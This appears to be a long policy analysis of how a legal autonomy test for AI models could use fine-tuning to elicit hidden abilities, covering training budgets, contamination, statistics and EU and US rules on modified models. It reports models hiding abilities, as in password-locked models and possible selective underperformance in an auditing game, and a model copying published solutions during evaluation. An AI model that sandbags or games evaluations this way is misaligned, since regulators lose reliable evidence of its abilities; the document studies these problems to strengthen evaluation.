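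A spending cap covers processors, experts' wages and fees for other models. The same sum will buy more training as prices fall, which is appropriate because outsiders will also be able to buy more with their money. A time limit gives the developer a predictable release date but is a poor measure of the amount of training, since an evaluator with 1,000 processors can do far more in a week than one with ten.

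The evaluator could also limit how many weights the training may change. According to *Token Buncher* (2025), LoRA generally updates only 1% to 2% as many weights as full fine-tuning. In a model with 100 billion weights, 1% is still a billion, which is more than enough to learn a new skill. The limit would have to be much lower to prevent teaching, and it might then prevent some elicitation as well.

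The best main limit is probably a cap on spending, combined with a list of permitted data. The size of the cap should depend on what the law is trying to prevent. If the concern is that someone outside the company will make M more autonomous, the evaluator should be able to spend about as much as that person realistically could. An evaluator who spent less would miss abilities the outsider could bring out, while spending much more would lead to M being restricted because of fine-tuning that nobody is likely to do.

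Outsiders' budgets differ greatly. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* notes that malicious actors vary in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the attacker with 8 GPU-hours would spend $24. The adversary that Wallace and colleagues imagined for gpt-oss had at least $1 million, more than 40,000 times as much.

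How outsiders could get access to M should narrow the choice. If the developer plans to release the weights, the relevant outsider is a well-funded group, because at least one such group will probably try to fine-tune M. If customers can only use a fine-tuning service, the limits of that service are a reasonable guide. If theft is the main concern, assuming a small budget makes little sense, since a group able to steal well-guarded weights can probably also pay for training. The assumed budget also has an upper limit, because an outsider who could build a comparable model from scratch would not need to steal M.

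### Scores at several amounts of training

Even with a well-chosen cap on training, a test measures the model's performance at only one amount of training. *SWE-smith* (2025) reports that a model with 32 billion weights solved 28.2% of SWE-bench Verified after training on 500 trajectories and 40.2% after about 5,000. If the legal test had used this benchmark with a pass mark of 35%, the model would have failed after the smaller amount of training and passed after the larger.

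Scores may keep rising with more training, leaving no obvious point at which to stop. *daVinci-Env* (2026) trained models with 32 and 72 billion weights and tested each with two scaffolds. In all four cases, each doubling of the number of training steps added roughly the same number of points, and scores were still rising at the largest number tested. *SWE-Dev* also found no levelling off in the range it tested.

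When fine-tuning recovers a hidden ability, adding more demonstrations can help little. With Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models, 512 good demonstrations were not much better than four on most tasks.

Suppose an evaluator trains two models, P and Q, on increasing numbers of permitted trajectories, and the threshold is again 50 tasks out of 100.

| Training trajectories | Tasks completed by P | Tasks completed by Q |
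|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 | 38 |
| 50 | 53 | 38 |
| 500 | 55 | 40 |
| 5,000 | 56 | 45 |
| 50,000 | 57 | 57 |

P gained 15 of its 19 extra tasks from the first 50 trajectories, so anyone with its weights and a modest budget could push it over the threshold. It probably had most of the ability already, and a low excess description length would support this. Q needed a training project on the scale of a commercial one. The models would look identical in a report that included only the first and last rows. A cap of 500 trajectories would class P, but not Q, as autonomous, which seems right if the law is about how easily a model can be modified.

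Q's project is plausible. *Marathoner* (2026) trained a model with 9 billion weights on 40,820 successful trajectories, collected by running a strong model, Kimi K3, on 53,000 tasks with each of three scaffolds. Producing that much data is expensive, but once someone publishes it, the next person pays only for the training. A regulator should therefore recheck which amounts count as easy when someone publishes a large new dataset.

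To measure the curve, the evaluator can train separate copies of M on random subsets of the data, as *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) did. Testing every copy on 100 eight-hour tasks would be expensive, so the evaluator could use shorter practice tasks to find the shape of the curve and run the full test at two or three amounts fixed in advance. It could start with the smallest amount and stop if M clearly passes. If a model completes about half of 100 tasks, luck can easily move its score by 5, so P's rise from 55 to 57 might be due to chance.

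### When training makes the model worse

Fine-tuning can also lower a model's scores. Xiao and colleagues trained GLM-4.5 on other data for comparison, and its AgencyBench average fell from 45.1% to 29.2% with a set of 260 trajectories and to 36.7% with a set of 7,610. In daVinci-Agency, training GLM-4.6 on about 60,000 trajectories from other models cut its SWE-bench Verified score from 60.8% to 18.4%.

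Training can lower a model's score even when the data is the model's own work. The same researchers trained GLM-4.6 on 2,786 of its own trajectories from isolated code changes, and its score fell to 16.6%. The 239 trajectories that helped came from chains of related changes, where the model had to build on its earlier work.

Training on something unrelated can also harm a model's performance. The first team in Taylor and colleagues' study trained two honest models to have odd habits, such as switching languages while reasoning, and both then did about 10 percentage points worse on hacking puzzles. The team left those puzzles out of the game for these models because it couldn't rule out that they had learned to underperform only in some situations. A legal evaluator would face the same uncertainty after a failed run.

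When Zhu and colleagues followed one agent through reinforcement learning on programming tasks, its reward for whole attempts rose steadily while the average quality of its individual steps fell. The trained agent would look better on an autonomy test but might be worse at work where one bad step does permanent harm.

A failed training run shouldn't count in the developer's favour. The score of the model as supplied still stands, and the evaluator should try another recipe. But testing many trained copies and reporting the best score would be unfair to the developer. Suppose five copies each complete half the tasks on average, and chance typically moves each score by 5 percentage points. The best of the five scores will average about 56%, comfortably over the threshold, even though no copy is better than the others. The evaluator should choose one copy using practice tasks and test only that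 copy.

It should also try the recipe first on a model whose response to training is already known. If that model improves and M doesn't, M may already be performing close to its limit. If both get worse, the recipe is at fault. The AI Security Institute's protocol includes a pilot study and a request that researchers report negative results as well as positive ones, which would make failed runs harder to hide.

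### Who does the training, and with what access

The developer usually has the best training software and already holds the weights, which is why OpenAI could do so much with gpt-oss. But a developer whose product depends on a low score has a reason to train badly, and it is hard to tell whether a low score comes from weak training or from a model with no further ability to elicit. A contractor is more independent, though it may want the developer's business again. If it works for several companies, it could carry knowledge from one to another. A regulator has the clearest duty to the public but may lack the staff and processors.

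An evaluator's access matters as much as its independence. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. Black-box access lets evaluators send prompts and read the output. Grey-box access can also let them fine-tune the model on their own data without the developer's filters. White-box access lets them see and change the model's internal workings and choose what the training rewards.

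An ordinary fine-tuning service is enough for training on format examples and M's successes. But the service may reject some of the data, and the evaluator can't see whether it carried out the training as requested. One check is to include a harmless habit in the data, such as giving every new file an unusual ending, and see whether the trained copy picks it up. Reinforcement learning in the evaluator's own practice environments needs more control, because the training program has to run M thousands of times and update it after each round.

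That doesn't require the developer to hand over the weights. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators can work through an interface to the developer's servers or go to the developer's premises. They say that external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models. Time is also an obstacle. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week, which leaves little time to train a model, discover that the run went wrong and retrain it.

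The best arrangement might be to divide the work between the regulator and the developer. The regulator or its contractor would choose the data, the recipe and the stopping point, and the developer would supply the processors and engineers. The regulator would keep the complete training logs, and only its own staff would see the test tasks.

### Keeping and deleting the trained copy

If the test works as intended, it may produce a model more autonomous than the one the developer submitted. If the law prohibits building such systems, the evaluator would need an exemption. A thief could also steal the fine-tuned copy instead of having to train M.

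OpenAI faced a similar problem with gpt-oss. It kept the adversarially trained versions internal, according to its model card, and Wallace and colleagues published only a general description of the training. A legal test would need firmer rules, because several organisations might handle the fine-tuned copy. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards from other industries that would suit such a test, including accounts that expire automatically, records of who did what, and a division of duties so no one person controls everything.

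LoRA makes it practical to divide control of the trained copy, because the weights it adds are useless without the original model. If the developer kept the original model and the regulator kept the only lasting copy of the added weights, neither could run the trained copy alone after the test.

Deleting the added weights immediately would be safest, but a developer that wants to challenge the result needs to be able to examine them. The regulator could keep them encrypted and offline until the time for an appeal has passed, then delete them and have a third party confirm the deletion. Some risk would remain, because anyone with M, the training data and the recipe could recreate the fine-tuned copy. The data and recipe therefore need similar protection, including from the developer, which could otherwise use them to improve its next product.

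## Keeping the test tasks apart from the training tasks

Model M completes 57 of the 100 test tasks after task-specific fine-tuning. That is good evidence of M's ability only if M hasn't practised the same tasks or close copies of them. Keeping the test secret isn't enough, because an evaluator can unknowingly train M on a public task that has the same solution as a secret one.

### Training, development and test tasks

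An evaluator who fine-tunes a model needs three separate sets of tasks:

- *Training tasks* change the model's weights. The model can attempt them as often as the evaluator likes, and the evaluator can show it solutions.
- *Development tasks* guide the evaluator's decisions, such as which data to use, when to stop and which trained copy to score. The model never trains on them.
- *Test tasks* produce the score. These are the held-out tasks, and the evaluator runs them only after making every other decision.

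Without a development set, the evaluator would have to use test scores to choose between trained copies of the model, which would partly fit the model to the test. This happened in Taylor and colleagues' auditing game.

METR's 2024 guidelines warn that if a model scores much higher on the development tasks than on the test tasks, and especially if it fails in different ways on the two sets, the evaluator may have fitted the model too closely to the development tasks. METR suggests also testing a less heavily fitted version, because overfitting can lower the test score as well as raise the development score.

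The gap is easier to interpret if the evaluator also measures it before training. Suppose that before training, M completes 45% of the development tasks and 38% of the test tasks. The test tasks are then about 7 points harder for M. If the scores after training are 75% and 57%, the gap has grown to 18 points, and much of M's improvement on the development tasks hasn't carried over to the test tasks.

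This check works only if the development tasks are as different from the training tasks as the test tasks are. If the development and training tasks involve the same few programs, M can do well on both by learning those programs, and the evaluator won't discover the problem until the final test.

### How different the test tasks should be

A *task family* is a group of tasks that share a template, a codebase or a solution method. The table shows four degrees of separation for a model that has practised fixing a date error in a payroll program.

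| What differs | Example of a test task | What success is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The same date error, as another customer describes it | M recognises the task, and may simply remember the repair |
| Instance | A different date error in the same payroll program | M can reuse a method and its knowledge of that program |
| Task family | A crash in a video player that M has never worked on | M can repair unfamiliar software |
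| Domain | Reconciling a company's accounts with a folder of invoices | M can plan, use tools and correct errors outside software |

Rewording the test tasks offers very little protection. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, altered the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without changing the underlying faults. Rewriting the problem descriptions lowered the scores of three models by 0 to 2 points. Renaming files, functions and other parts of the codebase lowered them by 6.0 to 7.4 points. When the researchers also reordered and rewrote some of the code, four models lost 6.0 to 14.4 points. The largest loss was for a model they tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leaked solutions.

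To check whether the changes had simply made the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied them to 110 tasks that were newer than one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 tasks (17.27%) with or without the changes, though it took more steps on the changed versions. With so few solved tasks, the comparison could have missed a small effect, but it supports the view that the models had been relying partly on familiar names in well-known code.

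When an autonomy test consists of software work, the evaluator should normally take the test tasks from different families than the training tasks. If the test only puts new faults in a program M trained on, M's score partly reflects its familiarity with that program. The score still has some value, since a company could fine-tune M on its own codebase and get the same advantage, but it doesn't show how well M works on programs it hasn't trained on.

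Success in a different domain is stronger evidence of general autonomy, but failure there is harder to interpret. M might fail to reconcile the accounts because it can't carry out a long task or because it doesn't know enough bookkeeping. A test for a law that restricts autonomy in general would need some tasks from other domains, along with easier questions to check that the model knows the subject.

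Another option is to separate the tasks by difficulty, as Wallace and colleagues did when they kept the professional hacking challenges out of gpt-oss's training. An autonomy test could train the model on two-hour tasks and score it on eight-hour ones. This makes the test tasks less likely to be close copies of the training tasks, and it tests whether the training helps with harder work.

This separates the tasks less well than a split by family, however, because the challenges came from public competitions and an easy puzzle can use the same technique as a hard one. A small gain is also ambiguous, since the training may have taught the model little or the professional challenges may have been too far beyond it. An evaluator could resolve much of this by also holding back some easy tasks from other families. If M improved on those but not on the eight-hour tasks, the training worked but didn't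 extend to longer work.

### How solutions reach the model

*BAITBENCH* (2026), which measures how often agents take shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, describes three ways information about a test can reach a model. Training and test items can share a source, a training item can be nearly identical to a test item, or someone can query the same test repeatedly and adjust the model to the results.

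Software tasks often come from the same codebase. The 731 public tasks in the original SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer software tasks, come from only 11 codebases. An evaluator who assigned these tasks to the three sets at random would almost certainly put tasks from the same codebase into both training and testing. Assigning each codebase to a single set prevents this, although two codebases may still share a library or a type of fault.

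Near-duplicates are harder to find because they may have few words in common. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. It looked for identical passages, retrieved pairs of similar tasks, and assessed whether the tasks overlapped in meaning. The comparison used the full task descriptions but not the reference answers. Two faults can have very different descriptions and the same repair, so an evaluator who has the solutions should compare those too.

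A model with internet access may be able to find the solution during the test. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one frontier model copied published solutions word for word from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. In later runs with an open network, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites on 32 of 642 tasks and downloaded the task's own codebase on 25.

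Wallace and colleagues let gpt-oss browse the web but blocked pages that might give away an answer, and they saw no cheating. Dan and colleagues blocked every connection except the one to the model. That is safer, but it also removes manuals and other references that a person doing the job would use. An evaluator could store approved copies of the documentation inside the test environment.

Neither method removes what a model learned before the test. Chen and colleagues had experts reveal the descriptions of SWE-bench Verified tasks a little at a time to models that couldn't see the code. For each model, the experts found clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, where the model supplied details they hadn't yet revealed, such as which file needed changing. A model might guess the file from general knowledge of a popular project, but guessing less plausibly explains the 18%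 or more of tasks on which a model recalled details of the actual solution or its tests.

Some tasks contain their own answers. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual review of an earlier version of the benchmark, which found that in 32.67% of successful repairs, the solution was already in the problem description or comments. Such a leak can raise a model's score even if the model has never seen the task before.

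In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* called SWE-bench Verified "increasingly contaminated" and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. By July, OpenAI had reported that the best models' success rate on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Copying during the test can't account for all of that progress. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks and cut off internet access, and the best system still completed 99.4% of the remaining 642. But the fixes were public before the developers trained these models, so memorization may still have helped. The benchmark is now too easy to serve as an autonomy test for the strongest models.

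Contamination also affects the evidence for fine-tuning, because so many public experiments use SWE-bench Verified. When an open model's score nearly triples after training, as Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct's did, some of the gain may come from better use of remembered code, but how much can't be determined from the experiments. An autonomy test would need new tasks whose solutions have never been public.

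### Recognising a remembered solution

If a model seems to have memorised the solution to a test task, METR's guidelines ask evaluators to collect specific evidence before they exclude the task. A high score is not sufficient evidence by itself, because the model may simply be good at that kind of work. More persuasive signs include:

- long passages that match an existing solution
- a solution that appears many times in the model's training data
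- a high score despite reasoning that shows little understanding
- a complete working program on the first try, on a task that normally takes repeated debugging

If memorisation significantly raised the score on a task, METR advises the evaluator to drop that task and reweight the others. If it affected several tasks, the evaluator may need to write replacements.

Comparing the model's solution with the official one helps detect copied text. *SWE Atlas* (2026) did this for successful attempts at reorganising code and writing tests, and found too little similarity for word-for-word memorisation to be a likely explanation. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't rule out contamination. A model might remember the idea behind a solution and write it differently.

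*Cross-Context Verification* suggests running the same task in several independent sessions. A model that has memorized a solution should keep producing it, while one that works the solution out each time should produce different versions. The check would be more useful for writing a long program than for fixing a bug that has only one sensible fix.

Developers can also screen their own results. According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic wrote in its release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 that it looked for signs of memorisation in three software benchmarks and excluded the flagged problems from the main scores. In a legal test, a developer would have an incentive to flag many of the tasks that its model completed, so an independent evaluator would have to check the evidence.

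### What repeated testing gives away

Even a new, secret test becomes less secure each time someone uses it. If M runs on its developer's servers, the text of every task passes through them. A developer that kept records of the tasks could train its next model to complete them, or to fail them. The evaluator therefore needs either strict control over those records or a supply of unused tasks.

Repeated testing also lets the developer benefit from luck, much as an evaluator could by reporting only the best of several trained copies. If the developer submits five slightly different models that would each complete 52 of the 100 tasks on average, the lowest of the five scores will average about 46. The developer could then sell that version as non-autonomous, although it is no less capable than the others. Fresh tasks alone wouldn't prevent this, so the evaluator would also have to consider the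 earlier results when a developer resubmits nearly the same model.

### Developers who prepare for the format

A developer can raise its model's score without obtaining any test tasks, for example by training the model on thousands of similar tasks in the same kind of scaffolding. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and distinguish it from training on the test data.

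To measure its effect, they compared 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion weights. They divided the models into those from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report practices such as including instructions and answers in the main training data. For the same computing power, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

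The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the remaining difference between the two groups was small and not statistically significant. The rankings also changed. On GSM8K, models moved 7.7 places on average, and one moved 21.

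In another experiment, the researchers changed only the format of two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. The newer models had no clear advantage when the test scored the probability each model assigned to the text of each answer, but they had a large advantage when the same questions appeared with lettered options, as in MMLU. Memorising the questions would have helped in both formats, so the newer models had probably become better at multiple choice.

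In an autonomy test, the equivalents of a multiple-choice test's lettered options are the command format, the limits on time and text, and the expectation that the model will continue without a user. If one developer has spent months preparing its model for these and another hasn't, the scores of the models as supplied will partly reflect that difference.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested the remedy more widely. They fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 trained models. For each one, they tried three training settings, chose the best version on a separate validation set, and scored it on the test set. An autonomy test needs the same split into training, validation and test tasks.

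They then measured how well the benchmarks agreed on which models were better, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and averages about 0 when they are unrelated. The average tau across pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 without the fine-tuning to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks would put a given pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time without the fine-tuning and 88% with it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

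This is good evidence for giving every model the same preparation before comparing them. It is weaker evidence about autonomy tests, because the models had at most 14 billion weights and most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks where fine-tuning gave odd results, such as no improvement in more than 20% of the models, but a regulator couldn't discard an autonomy test for that reason.

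A consistent ranking also doesn't determine where to put a legal threshold. If the regulator set the threshold at 50 tasks by looking at models as supplied, it would be stricter for fine-tuned models. The regulator would therefore have to set it using models that had received the standard preparation.

The choice of training data can also affect scores a great deal. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained copies of one small mathematics model, each on 1,000 examples from one of four datasets. The copies' scores on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, differed by more than 16 points. A regulator would therefore need to choose the training data before testing and use the same data for every model.

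Their alternative needs only one example with a known answer. After learning from that example, the model practises on the test questions themselves and is rewarded for giving its own most common answer. To check for overfitting, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of the questions and scored them on the other half, and the results were nearly the same. The method would suit an autonomy test poorly, because it would expose secret tasks during training and because there is no simple way to take a majority vote between 20 different working programs.

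Equal preparation may also conflict with a limit on training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models generally needed significant fine-tuning before they could be compared fairly, and the datasets used were far larger than the few hundred trajectories that a strict cap might allow. Under a small cap, models with earlier preparation would keep some of their advantage.

*Leaderboard Incentives* proves that current benchmarks create a contest between developers with no Nash equilibrium, meaning that some developer can always gain by changing strategy alone. Under mild conditions, tuning every model before the test produces exactly one equilibrium, which ranks the models by their underlying quality. Developers in that contest want high scores, but they may want low ones in an autonomy test that can restrict a product, so the result doesn't necessarily apply there. Standard preparation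 would still give developers less to gain from withholding agentic training until after the test.

### How much a score of 57 proves

Even with no leaks, 100 tasks are only a sample of the work M might do. If the tasks are independent, a 95% confidence interval for M's completion rate is approximately

57 ± 1.96 × √(57 × 43 / 100) = 57 ± 9.7

or about 47% to 67%. The threshold of 50% is well inside this range. A model that would complete exactly half of all such tasks would score 57 or more about one time in ten.

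Tasks in the same family aren't independent. If M can repair one fault in a program, it is more likely to be able to repair the next. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026), a study of whether models recognise insufficient evidence, rated 40 outputs for each condition, but they all came from eight task templates. The paper acknowledges that these were not 40 independent tasks and that its confidence intervals ignore the grouping. It also documents no check for overlap between its training and evaluation prompts.

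Suppose M's 100 tasks form 20 families of five, with a correlation of 0.3 between results in the same family. A standard correction gives the number of independent tasks that would provide the same precision:

effective sample = 100 / (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3) = 100 / 2.2 ≈ 45

The interval widens to about 43–71%. If the true rate were exactly 50%, a score of at least 57 would now occur about one time in six.

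Adding tasks helps much less if they come from the same families. The test would need about 193 independent tasks for a score of 57% to put the whole interval above 50%. With five tasks per family, that means 85 families, or 425 tasks. But 1,000 tasks from the original 20 families would be equivalent to only about 64 independent ones. An evaluator with money for more tasks should spend it on new codebases and types of problem.

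The evidence that the training improved M's score on these tasks is much stronger. Trained M completed 19 more of them than the original, and if it also completed all 38 tasks that the original did, the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. So the evaluator can be confident that M improved but still unsure whether its true completion rate is above the threshold.

Now suppose an audit finds that 15 of the test tasks had near-duplicates in the training data, and that M solved all 15. On the other 85 tasks, M solved 42:

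42 / 85 = 49.4%

M is now just below the threshold, and one more success would have put it above. The confidence interval runs from about 39% to 60%, even if we treat the tasks as independent.

The evaluator should exclude any test task that has a near-duplicate in the training set, whether or not M solved it. Removing only the successes would unfairly lower M's score. Excluding the successes also doesn't show that M lacked the ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without training on the near-duplicates.

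If the as-supplied results show that the original M had already solved five of the 15 tasks with near-duplicates, its score on the other 85 rose from 33 to 42. Training would then have added 9 successes on the clean tasks and 10 on the 15 with near-duplicates, so more than half of the apparent gain would have come from 15% of the test.

Writing 15 replacement tasks would bring the test back to 100 tasks, and M would need to complete at least eight of the new ones to reach 50. If it completes them at the same rate as the other 85, its chance of reaching 50 is slightly less than half.

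## Whether the law would treat the trained model as the same system

Suppose Model M passes the autonomy test after fine-tuning, with no leaked tasks and a score well above the threshold. Its developer could still argue in court that the evaluator created a different system, and that any restriction should apply to that system instead of M. No court has ruled on this argument, because no law in force contains an autonomy test. But regulators and legislators have written rules on when a modified model counts as a new one, mainly to determine which company must comply after someone changes a model. These rules would usually treat M and its fine-tuned copy as one model, based more on who did the training or how little computing power it took than on how much M's abilities changed.

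### The European Commission's guidelines

Under the EU AI Act, fine-tuning can turn a general-purpose model into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat an outside company that modifies a model as the provider of a new model, with a provider's legal duties, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

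Because a significant change is hard to identify, the guidelines add an indicative threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model. A modification that uses more than this probably creates a new model. An outsider who can't find out or estimate the original amount can instead use a third of 10²⁵ operations (single steps of arithmetic) for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for any other. The main threshold is relative because a larger model needs more computing power to learn from the same extra data. The European Commission expects outsiders to reach this threshold only in exceptional circumstances.

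The figure doesn't apply to the original provider. Under the guidelines, a model's life begins with its main pre-training run, and any later work on it by the provider, or on the provider's behalf, is part of the same model's development. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that this includes fine-tuning. The original provider could therefore train M as much after its release as before, and it would still count as the same model.

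The EU Code of Practice also defines "model" broadly, to include versions fine-tuned for different purposes, so a company that signs the Code can't treat its chat and coding versions as unrelated when it assesses risk. The Code governs what signatories do with their own models, so the guidelines are more relevant to a version made by an outsider.

The one-third figure still appears to be current. In May 2026 the European Commission's page for the guidelines dated them 18 July 2025 and listed no later version. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's July update, gives two different 2026 dates for guidelines on general-purpose models, but its description matches the 2025 text, so the dates are probably mistakes. The update also lists no change to the rules on modified models among the amendments to the Act that took effect that month. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies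 obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the EU AI Office's published answers to common questions explain that responsibility may shift with how much the model is modified and who has operational control of the result.

The guidelines don't bind the courts. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

### How the guidelines would apply to Model M

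The answer depends first on who does the training.

| Who fine-tunes M for the test | Likely treatment under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| The developer, on the regulator's instructions | Same model, however much training it does |
| A contractor acting for the developer | Same model, however much training it does |
| The regulator, or an evaluator independent of the developer | New model only if the change is significant, with one third of M's training compute as the indicative line |

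All three could use the same data and recipe and end up with identical weights. Harding and Sharadin, who identify a model by its architecture and weights, would call the result a different model from M in every case. Under the guidelines, the answer can vary from case to case because they are meant to assign duties to companies.

It is harder to say who has modified M when an evaluator trains it through the developer's interface. A footnote in the guidelines suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who has modified a model, and gives fine-tuning through an interface as an example. If the regulator chooses the data and the developer runs the training on its own servers, the developer controls the weights but the regulator decides how they change.

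For an independent evaluator, the amount of computing power is unlikely to be a problem. Suppose the developer used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train M, and the evaluator's fine-tuning uses 10²²:

10²² / (5 × 10²⁶) = 0.00002 = 0.002%

One third of M's training would be about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly 17,000 times as many as the evaluator's run used. Even if the evaluator didn't know how much computing power was used to train M, the fallback threshold for a model with systemic risk would be more than 300 times what the run used.

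The guidelines include a formula that converts these figures into processor time. It multiplies the number of processors by the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. If a processor peaks at 10¹⁵ operations a second, runs at 40% of that speed and costs $3 an hour, the evaluator's run takes about 7,000 processor-hours and costs about $21,000. Training that reached the one-third line would cost about $350 million.

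The evaluator would also have to count the computing power used to produce any non-public training data, including discarded attempts. If it generated 100 samples and kept the best ten, all 100 would count. Golubev and colleagues, who trained a model only on its successful attempts, would have to count the failed ones too. The added computing power still wouldn't bring a typical test near the legal threshold.

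The one-third figure is only indicative, however, and the test is whether the change is significant. M's developer could argue that fine-tuning changed the model's capability significantly, since it raised the number of completed tasks by half, from 38 to 57. This argument might succeed, but the developer would in effect be admitting that anyone with M's weights, the right data and about $21,000 of processor time can change the product significantly, which is what a regulator worried about easy modification needs to establish.

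The reasoning behind the line also favours the regulator. The European Commission holds that an original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the line will change a model's systemic risk. By implication, a provider can be expected to foresee at least some effects of much smaller modifications and include them in its risk assessment. Evidence of what M does after light fine-tuning would then be relevant to its developer's duties even if the trained copy were legally a separate model. It could also be relevant to whether M counts as posing systemic risk, since autonomy can be decisive according to the Commission's answers to common questions.

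Creating a new model wouldn't necessarily make the evaluator its provider, because a provider also places the model on the market. A copy made only for a test probably isn't placed on the market. But Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that a company never releases to the public. One example in the guidelines is a model used internally for work that is essential to a service for others, or that affects people's rights. An autonomy statute could remove any doubt by exempting test copies.

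### Why computing power is a poor guide to ability

A compute threshold appeals to regulators because developers can estimate training compute before they start, whereas they have to test a model's ability afterwards. In pre-training, more compute improves ability fairly predictably, but the relationship is much weaker in fine-tuning.

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine how developers could make a model more capable without crossing a legal compute threshold. In one example, a developer trains a model using just less compute than the threshold, then fine-tunes it on general data. If the law doesn't add the compute from both stages together, the developer avoids the duties that would apply to an equally capable model trained in a single run. Executive Order 14110, the main US rule at the time but since revoked, was unclear on whether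 fine-tuning counted.

They propose counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training. The figure comes from a known relationship between computing power and a model's test loss, its average error in predicting new text. They estimate that a 2% fall in loss is enough to be confident that a model has really improved, and calculate the extra computing power needed as

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

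or 14.4% more than the original, which they round up to 15%. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the computing power of pre-training and sometimes less than 0.01%, so their rule would leave nearly all of it uncounted. They regard this as an advantage. One public site already hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models, too many for a regulator to follow.

Their proposal is stricter than the one-third line, but M's fine-tuning would still be 7,500 times too small to count. They also assume that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's general abilities, which may be true of predicting ordinary text. But an autonomy test measures something narrower, and a model can get much better at finishing long tasks while its average loss on text barely changes. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge exceptions in a footnote, citing a training method that greatly improved performance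 on some tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of the original computing power.

The two models P and Q from the discussion of training amounts illustrate the problem. P crossed the threshold after 50 trajectories and Q only after 50,000. Suppose each has a trillion weights and took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and each trajectory contains 50,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. A standard approximation, which the guidelines also use, is

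C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the number of operations, P the number of weights and D the number of tokens. One pass through the data takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations for the first model and 1.5 × 10²² for the second. These are 0.000003% and 0.003% of the original training. A rule based on one third or 15% would treat both as trivial, although P is far easier to push over the threshold.

The amount of computing power used in fine-tuning also doesn't indicate whether the model got better or worse. Training on other models' trajectories made GLM-4.6 much worse at software repair, while OpenAI's attempt to improve gpt-oss at hacking had little effect. Developers can even make a model more capable without further training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power when a model runs can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute.

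Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, would keep a compute threshold but combine it with an assessment of whether the modification creates a new risk or increases an existing one. They also recommend keeping the unmodified model, so that investigators can reproduce a harmful output and find out whether it came from the original or from the modification. An autonomy test makes a similar comparison when it reports the as-supplied and trained scores together. But Hacker and Holweg want to divide responsibility between two companies after a modification, whereas an autonomy test examines what one company's model would become if somebody modified it.

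### Fine-tuned models in US state law

California nearly enacted a rule for such cases. Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of over $10 million, would have created a new covered model. Fine-tuning with fewer operations would have created a "covered model derivative". The bill would have required developers to test for the dangers of both originals and derivatives, and to describe how their tests assessed the risks of later modifications.

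M would have been a covered model, and the evaluator's fine-tuning run would have been 3,000 times too small to create another. It is less clear whether the trained copy would have been a derivative. As Pistillo and Villalobos describe the bill, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so on a literal reading the evaluator's $21,000 run would not qualify. But the definition also included a copy of a covered model combined with other software, which could describe M in its scaffolding. Another gap was that fine-tuning wouldn't have counted at all if the original model was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

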